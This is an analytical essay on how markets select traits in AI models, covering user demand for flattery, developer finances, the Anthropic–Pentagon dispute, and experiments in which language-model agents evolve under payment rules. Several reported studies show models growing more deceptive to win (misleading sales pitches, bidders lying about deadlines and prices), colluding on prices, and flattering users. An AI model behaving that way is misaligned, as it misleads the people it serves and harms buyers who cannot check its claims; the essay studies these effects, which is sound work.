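On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some wrote about GPT-4o as a lost friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The company soon made GPT-5 warmer too. The protest is better evidence of demand for warmth and familiarity than for extreme flattery, because OpenAI had withdrawn the extremely flattering April version of GPT-4o months earlier.

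A small group of attached users delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model there on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan could no longer choose it, but most of those who could had evidently moved on.

### Experiments on flattery

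Myra Cheng and colleagues directly tested whether people prefer flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, participants read replies to hypothetical disputes, and in another they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Some participants got a model that took their side, and others got one that did not. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher in quality. They also had more trust in its competence and integrity.

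These participants each saw one kind of model, but customers can compare several. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

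Flattery wins approval only up to a point, though. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people judge replies to conflicts at home and at work, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Quality ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell for flattering ones. In most conditions, people also found the flattering replies less warm.

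*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones, one soft and one hard. On five-point scales, the ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. The odds of participants becoming less confident in their opinion were also about five times as high with the objective version. Yet conversations with it were just as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges, against 3.38 with the ordinary assistant and 3.28 with the hard sycophantic version. A developer who measured only conversation length would therefore have had no reason to prefer sycophancy.

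The ordinary assistant may have done well because its developer had already used human ratings to tune it to people's taste. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets of human preferences between model replies, grading whether each reply's agreement with the user was warranted. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Such ratings therefore seem to encourage flattery in some kinds of conversation but hardly at all in others.

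These results fit a simple model in which users like a certain amount of agreement and dislike both more and less. Let *z* be how agreeable a product is, *z*\* the level users like best, and *k* how strongly they react to a departure from it, so that growth falls by *k*(*z* − *z*\*)². If products are spread symmetrically around their average, the covariance in Price's equation is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = 2k\,(z^* - \bar z)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

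The pressure towards flattery is strong while products are blunter than people like. It disappears when the average reaches *z*\* and reverses beyond that, roughly as it did in April 2025. Consumer choice therefore need not lead to ever more flattery, but it would still hold products at a level of agreement that people enjoy, which may be well above the level that is good for them. The experiments can't locate either level in a real market, since nobody in them paid for anything or used a model for months. People's preferences also differ. In the study with three AIs, 45.4% of the participants chose something other than the flattering one, enough to support a rival product. Later experiments put language models into simulated markets and come closer to testing the effects of competition itself.

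### How revenue becomes computing power

A developer uses the revenue from a successful product to buy computing power, which goes partly to answering customers' requests and partly to training the next model. A better model then brings in more revenue. This loop amplifies early differences, because a developer whose model happens to suit this year's biggest spenders can buy more chips to build next year's model.

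Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown very fast. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in about $67 billion a year. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put it near $70 billion in September 2026, citing unnamed sources. The 2025 and 2026 figures are all unaudited, but Anthropic's are firmer than the Axios figure because they come from a securities filing and reports on its results.

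Suppliers of computing power are expanding to match. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to a count made after first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Much of the spending is not tied to any one developer.

A shortage of chips can also limit sales directly. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that if the computing capacity isn't there, "Anthropic cannot sell the intelligence". Developers therefore sign contracts years ahead. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly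 more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and the total is more than thirteen times that revenue.

A company with commitments on this scale has to grow. If it only kept its current customers happy, its revenue would not cover its computing costs, so it would need to win new customers, sell more to existing ones, or raise money from investors.

### Investors

Investors choose among developers by what they expect of them in the future, so their funding makes developers less dependent on customers, who choose mostly by what a product does now. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. With that much cash, it can lose or refuse some customers, which a company that needs each month's revenue to pay its bills cannot do.

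How much such developers rely on investors to cover losses depends on how those losses are measured. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge recorded because the company's value had risen, which made notes that convert into its shares worth more. Its operating loss in the first half was $693 million, on revenue of about $16.3 billion. For the third quarter, Observer gives an operating margin of minus 3%, while Mowshowitz cites plus 11% on an adjusted measure and calls the company profitable. On either measure, Anthropic was close to covering its current costs, and it needs outside money mainly to expand.

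The same investors press for growth because expected growth is built into the price they pay. In November 2026 Anthropic offered shares at $70 to $78. The top of that range valued the company at about $1.02 trillion, or fifteen times its annualised third-quarter revenue. A few weeks earlier some investors had valued it at roughly $2 trillion, then at about $1.5 trillion after it disclosed some financial details. Wider unease about debt and interest rates probably explains part of the fall. Still, Mowshowitz described even 45% quarterly growth, which would more than quadruple revenue in a year, as "not good growth", though no ordinary customer would hold that rate against a supplier.

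Some investors also have a financial interest in what kind of AI succeeds. Along with the share offering, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of stock privately to partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which make chips or rent out computing power. These partners can profit both as shareholders and as suppliers from a system that uses a lot of computing. If a developer learned to do the same work with a tenth of the chips, its customers and perhaps its other shareholders would benefit, but its suppliers might lose sales. That loss may be smaller than it seems, because cheaper AI may also sell in far greater quantities.

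Anthropic has tried to limit what investors can demand. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law it is incorporated under requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force a change of course by voting, but they can sell their shares. If the share price fell, Anthropic would have to issue more new shares to pay for the same computing power.

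Investors can also influence how a company describes itself. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to make the company look as normal as possible. He also read in it a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models come to improve themselves. If investors share that belief, they will favour systems that are good at AI research, even before any customer has a use for that skill. Whether safety itself can attract buyers or capital is covered later, in the discussion of competition between developers.

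### Governments as buyers

A government can buy AI like any large customer, but it can also forbid others to buy it. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, involved both powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025, the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model or enforce these limits by technical means.

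That autumn the Department asked for a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Department's secretary, told the company's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to agree.

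Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude from its systems (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). By mid-June the Department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

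The direct loss was small. The agreement was worth $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In the sum at the start of this section, losing a buyer with that share and steady purchases lowers the growth factor by only about 0.005, and Anthropic's total revenue then grew by a factor of about 2.45. Anthropic's other business was at far greater risk, because companies that sell to the Department might have dropped Claude to be safe. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to cancellations.

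Consumers, by contrast, moved toward Claude, at least for a time. The day after the President's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, whose maker had just announced an agreement with the Department. Download rankings measure short-term interest rather than lasting use. Anthropic's revenue also rose substantially that spring, which rules out a general collapse in demand. The rise can't be credited to the dispute, because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses and it released new models in the same period.

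The courts have split. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism, though the judge accepted that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way, two to one, under a different statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might alter it to prevent uses that the Department considers authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does", whatever its reasons.

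The second ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported the government's opposition on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors that rely on Claude still risk breaches of contract and sudden disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

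The Department seems to want both Claude's abilities and a supplier with no say over how its models are used, and it could not get both from Anthropic. It valued Claude enough to keep negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. But the Department was prepared to give up Claude to get a supplier with no such say.

### Where the selectors conflict

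| Who selects | How | Traits they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Business buyers | Trials, then repeat spending | Capability, reliability, acceptable terms; low price among close substitutes |
| Consumers | Ratings, use, subscriptions, protest | Warmth, familiarity, a moderate amount of agreement |
| Investors | Funding and share prices, based on forecasts | Fast growth in revenue; skills expected to pay later, such as AI research |
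| US defence buyers | Contracts, and bans on others' use | Capability; few limits set by the supplier |

All four groups favour capability, though consumers may notice it least. The market therefore selects for capability more steadily than for any other trait, and traits correlated with it will spread too.

Business customers and chat users differ in how much they want a model to agree with them. A company that uses a model to review code loses money if the model approves bad code to please the programmer, while people chatting about their opinions were less satisfied when the assistant was objective. A developer can partly avoid this conflict by fine-tuning the same model into several products, or by letting users choose how the model talks to them. This works less well when the same person wants candour at work and comfort at home, or when developers use chat ratings to train a model that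 businesses also use.

Limits on use are harder to vary by customer. Anthropic already had separate terms for the military, and the dispute arose over the two limits it would not drop for any customer. Consumers and employees may stay with a company because it refuses certain work, but they would have little reason to if it refused only in its consumer contracts. Whether a company keeps such limits then depends on which buyers matter most to its revenue, and on whether a government is allowed to use its power over other buyers to gain more influence than its own purchases would give it.

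Some people affected by these systems belong to none of the four groups. In Cheng's experiments, participants who had talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. The other person in the conflict could not rate the model or cancel a subscription to it.

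## Experiments that put language models under market selection

Sales records rarely show whether a trait spread because customers preferred it or because developers changed their models for other reasons. Researchers can separate these causes in a small artificial market, where they set the payments and record every copy. Since 2024, several groups have put language models into such markets or trained them to win in them.

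### An arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up twenty agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, they all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

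Each agent started with 1,000 units. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random. Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. The prompts therefore varied, passed from parent to offspring and left unequal numbers of descendants, as Lewontin's conditions require.

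The agents weren't told what the market paid for, and neither was Claude when it rewrote the prompts. The agents also got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could plan to exploit the rules. Selection could still change the population, as it changed the average firm in Alchian's example of rising wages.

Pilgrim and colleagues tried two payment rules. One charged 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. The other charged 1 unit for each output token and nothing for errors. They also ran a neutral condition without payments, in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

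| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The agents' accounts explain most of this. With accuracy *a* and *t* tokens per answer, an agent's average profit per round under the two rules is

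$$\pi_{\text{error}} = 100 - 500(1-a), \qquad \pi_{\text{token}} = 100 - t$$

An agent fined for errors breaks even at 80% accuracy, and an agent charged for tokens breaks even at 100 tokens. The two rules were about equally harsh at the start, since an agent with 37% accuracy loses 215 units a round and one that writes 309 tokens loses 209. Either would go bankrupt in its fifth round.

By the last round, the average agent was earning 70 units in the error market but still losing 60 in the token market. At that rate, an average agent in the token market would go bankrupt in its seventeenth round. So the token market had not settled when the experiment ended, and more rounds would probably have favoured even shorter answers.

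The agents inherited their traits as English text, so anyone can read what evolved. Later prompts in the error market included instructions to work step by step and double-check. Later prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents remaining at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

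### Correlated traits

The token market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, yet accuracy fell to 10%. The agents had no calculator, and the experimenters had switched off the model's extended reasoning mode, so the model had to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers reliably. Writing out the working used tokens, so a prompt that forbade it saved the agent money but made its answers much less accurate.

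Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that two traits rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means no such relation. Price's equation shows how such a tie passes selection from one trait to the other. Suppose that an agent's growth *w* falls by *b* for every token it uses, and that whatever else affects *w* has nothing to do with accuracy. Then

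$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,t) = -b\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w,a) = -b\,r\,\sigma_t\,\sigma_a$$

where *r* is the correlation and each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the agents differ in that trait. Dividing each covariance by the σ of its own trait leaves −*b*σ<sub>t</sub> for tokens and *r* times as much for accuracy. Selection that lowers token use by one standard deviation will therefore lower accuracy by 0.82 of a standard deviation, even if nobody in the market ever looks at accuracy.

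If token use and accuracy had been uncorrelated, charging for tokens would not have changed accuracy, and if the correlation had been negative, charging would have raised it. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from how the model does arithmetic and not from the market. A developer could therefore change it. If the agents had a calculator, charging for tokens might well cause prompts that used it to spread, and accuracy could then rise as costs fell.

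Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models are more accurate when they write out their working. They also cite an experiment with a result that no buyer of code would have expected, in which fine-tuning models on insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated settings. The flattery that came with OpenAI's training on user ratings may be another unexpected side effect, although users may have been partly rewarding the flattery itself.

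### Selection or rewriting?

The neutral condition tests whether rewriting alone could have changed the population. Accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, this rise isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it is about half as large as the 57-point rise in the error market. It belongs to the second term of Price's equation, the change made during copying.

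The final gap between the two conditions, 94% against 67%, is therefore a safer measure of selection's effect in the error market. The extra tokens that agents used in that market can't be attributed to selection, because final token use did not differ significantly from that of the neutral population. The result from the token market is much firmer, because the population finished 57 points below the neutral one in accuracy even though rewriting tended to raise it.

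The neutral condition measures how Claude rewrites ordinary prompts, but Claude may make terse prompts even terser. If so, selection would have started the trend and rewriting would have accelerated it. Having Claude rewrite the evolved prompts for a few rounds without selection would show whether Claude does this.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment without a neutral condition. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets double the amount. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, giving grew substantially in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o, the agents' average wealth declined slightly in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, several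 promising runs collapsed.

Cooperation can evidently increase under selection, at least when agents see how their partners have treated others. But Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that new Claude agents were more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Their agents also knew the rules and reasoned about them, so the results combine selection with deliberate strategy. Small differences at the start may have mattered too. The first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average in the three successful Claude runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures.

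### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed the models' weights instead of their prompts. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty customers, voters or readers with different biographies, each of whom chose one message. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience chose, and in one version they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

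The table gives the results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained counterpart minus 50%, in percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain | Misleading or false messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
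| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise, which was Llama's, is also smaller than it sounds, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In one misleading pitch, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts is more worrying, since they nearly tripled, from about 17 to 48 per thousand.

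The judge's errors matter when the rates are this low. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgments by hand on twenty messages for each kind of harm and found them mostly reliable. But twenty messages are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, which alone would produce about as many flagged pitches as Qwen had before training.

Winning and dishonesty were only loosely related in these results. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, but its pitches were misleading more often. Llama became more popular on social media while its false posts fell by more than a quarter. Training still raised win rates when El and Zou described the audience by traits such as age and income instead of by biography. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric increased with both kinds of audience description, but with the trait-based one, false election claims did not increase on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour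 fell slightly.

The persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 comparisons between pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, participants chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the result with the simulated audience. But they saw only descriptions and never received the products, so they could not find out whether a product matched its pitch. The test also did not measure whether the false claims caused their preference.

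### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In El and Zou's experiment, falsehood may be a correlated trait that comes along with persuasive writing. Lying helped more directly in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where two agents bid for a contract and a client played by GPT-4o chose between them based on what they said. One client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior bidder could do it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, while the senior bidder needed 10 days but charged at least $6,500. Each bidder had to admit missing a requirement or lie about it, and the client could not check.

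Agents based on six models each reflected on the outcome of one bidding session and then rewrote their own instructions once. None had permission to deceive. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures also rose for the other five models, whose win rates after rewriting were between 20% and 44%.

Before any rewriting, the six models had already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, so the experiment is better evidence that deception increased than that it emerged. The gain in win rates is also hard to interpret, because the two bidders' win rates for the initial bids add up to far less than 100%, even though the client was instructed to name a winner.

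Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a strategy that no alternative can displace once most of a population follows it. A single rewrite by a single agent can't test that. They also guided some agents towards honesty. With this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every time in a smaller test on ten contracts. The share of its turns containing falsehoods fell from 82% to about 40%, but its total number of false claims per session rose, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would do.

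Competition can also fail because sellers collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for rival products. Each saw the other's prices but not its costs or profits, and they could not communicate. After each of three rounds, a model studied the records and rewrote a prompt that both sellers shared. Even without this prompt, the sellers charged more than the competitive price. With it, their prices became steadier and each seller's profit came closer to what a monopolist would earn on that product, though total profit did not rise significantly.

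The evolved prompts contained advice such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and following when its prices drift upwards. But the model that rewrote the prompts had to raise the two sellers' combined profit, and both sellers received the same prompt. The set-up is closer to two shops using one supplier's pricing software than to two independent rivals.

Collusion between identical agents seems to break down easily when one of them is replaced by a different kind of agent. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two identical, patient agents settled at about $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. When a language model faced a simple program that learns prices by trial and error, the price was only 2% to 8% above the competitive price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised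 experiment in which prices were higher when agents kept meeting the same rival than when they changed rivals. The operator of a marketplace controls which agents meet, so it can make collusion harder without changing the agents.

### Selection across a population and learning by one agent

These experiments have different things evolving, even though several of them use the word "evolution".

| Experiment | What changes | What changes it |
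|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The mix of prompts in a population | Bankruptcy and copying |
| Vallinder and Hughes | The mix of strategies in a population | Survival of the richer half, and new agents' reasoning |
| El and Zou | The weights of one model | Fine-tuning on the messages an audience preferred |
| Ying and colleagues | The instructions of one agent | The agent's own reflection on a session |
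| Tian | One prompt shared by two sellers | Rewriting by another model |

Only the arithmetic market isolates selection across a population. No agent in it changed its behaviour in response to a payment, yet the population's accuracy still collapsed. In Price's terms, the fine-tuning and rewriting experiments are mostly about revision, and they don't show one lineage displacing another. They are still relevant to markets because developers and agents revise towards whatever sells.

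The distinction affects what a remedy must do. An operator who worries about an agent like Ying's can forbid it to rewrite its own instructions, or review each new version. Neither would have helped in the arithmetic market, where the payment rule caused the problem and no agent did anything an inspector could identify as wrong. A supplier's restrictions on training can also block one kind of fine-tuning and allow others. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election task, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

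### Buyers who check

None of these simulations included customers who could check what they bought and switch sellers if it was bad. In the token market, answers still sold for 100 units when nine out of ten were wrong, an error rate that a real buyer of arithmetic would quickly notice.

The experiment's averages give a rough idea of how much checking would be enough to favor accurate agents. Suppose a market charges 1 unit per token and fines an average of *F* units per error, counting errors that go uncaught. An agent like those that evolved in the error market would then pay 443 + 0.06*F* per answer, and one like those from the token market would pay 160 + 0.90*F*. The error-market agent, which is more accurate, has the lower bill once *F* exceeds about 337. With a fine of 500, the buyer would have to catch about two thirds of all errors. If a caught error cost the seller 5,000, perhaps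 because the customer left for good, catching one in fifteen would be enough. Both kinds of agent would need to earn more than 100 units per answer to stay in business, but this wouldn't change which one has the lower bill.

Economic theorists have modelled imperfect inspection more carefully, as a later section explains, and there is also some experimental evidence. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared two simulated markets, one where sellers risked only their reputations and one where buyers could also challenge claims that a seller had guaranteed. With guarantees, deception was close to zero even when the platform raised its fees or sellers were in financial distress, and sellers earned higher profits. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) also focuses on the marketplace operator, who can set penalties for dishonesty without altering the models.

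The arithmetic market is therefore a better guide to some markets than to others. Customers who buy code can run it, so they are likely to abandon a model that uses fewer tokens but gets things wrong. Someone who buys a summary of a long report instead of reading the report may never learn what the summary left out. Developers and customers have to pay for computation in both cases, which gives them a reason to use fewer tokens, but Pilgrim and colleagues expect trouble mainly where nobody verifies the work.

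It is unknown how fast any of this would happen in a real market. The twenty agents all ran on one model and started with a balance that ran out in five rounds. They faced far harsher selection than most commercial products do, and no developer was trying to repair them. Real markets also mix models from several developers. Mixing models weakened price collusion, and it may weaken other results that depend on identical agents. The payment rules in the experiments were fixed, whereas a real buyer who gets bad answers can change the contract.

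Inspection may also fail to prevent deception when competition is strongest. In the market with guarantees, deception stayed near zero under every kind of pressure the experimenters applied except a price war. When sellers had to undercut one another, deception rose to roughly the level of the market without guarantees.

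## What competition between developers does to safety

AI developers compete on speed as well as price. Testing a model takes weeks and uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model, so a careful developer risks releasing its model after a careless one. If the first to release gets most of the reward, competition favours carelessness even when every developer would prefer to be careful.

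### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

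A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. The follower then gets almost *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking therefore pays whenever

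$$s-\Delta > s(1-e), \qquad \text{that is, whenever} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and the leader can't keep its place with a safety level above Δ/*e*.

Suppose the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. With *e* at 1, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.3, the size of its lead, and still win, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* at 0.5, it can set its safety at 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower would cut its own safety to just under 0.5 and win, because that gives it a payoff of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins in both cases, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the follower gains nothing by cutting its own.

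Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the leads that could arise, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by skimping. For μ = 3 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 40% |
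| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

When every team's capability is public, adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the winner's lead. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so with μ = 3 it falls from 1 with two teams to 0.5 with five. Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team cuts its precautions when it learns that a rival is close, but can be at most completely safe when it learns that it is far ahead.

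Both patterns have exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little.

People seem to behave much as the follower in the model threatens to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's previous choices and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for instance by merging projects or sharing discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model's public-information version to another idea,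 a commitment by companies to share extreme profits.

### When regulation helps

The model has a single finish line, but AI developers sell many products before reaching one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, with a modest benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe teams move at speed 1. Unsafe teams move at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* a setback makes them lose everything they have earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, so this second model describes selection among ways of developing AI.

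If the final prize is close, it swamps everything else. Set the average payoff of a safe team racing another safe team at 1. The payoffs are then:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 2*v*(1 − *p*) | *v*(1 − *p*) |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But safety spreads by copying only if a team that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often does better by being safe, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development (*v* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

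Regulation helps when the risk is between the two thresholds. At a 60% risk, an unsafe team competing with a safe one earns 1.2 and the safe team earns nothing, so unsafe development spreads until every team earns only 0.6. A rule that made every team safe would raise this to 1. At a 20% risk, teams earn 1.2 each when all are unsafe, and the same rule would reduce that by a sixth. Above 78%, teams choose safety even without the rule. As more teams join, the middle range grows and the range in which safety spreads without regulation disappears.

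A regulator shouldn't adopt the 33% threshold as it stands, because Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses. They got the same result when they considered disasters that harm every team in the race, but they left out people outside the race. If every disaster harmed outsiders ten times as much as it harmed the team, the total harm would be eleven times as large and the threshold would fall from 33% to 3%.

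In a long race, ordinary sales matter far more than the prize. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round's sales are worth 4. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize comes to 100 a round, but over a million rounds it comes to only 0.01. In races that long, safe teams tend to prevail, as do teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. When the risk is low, Han and colleagues find that teams are more cautious than is good for them, so a regulator would do better to encourage speed.

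Whether AI is a short race depends partly on what developers believe. A company that expects to automate AI research within two years has more reason to skimp on safety than one that expects to sell software for decades.

### Safety as a selling point

Both models assume that precautions slow a developer down and bring it little benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims outright that human-level AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. This may be true in a single race to a distant goal, but it is less obviously true when developers have to sell a product.

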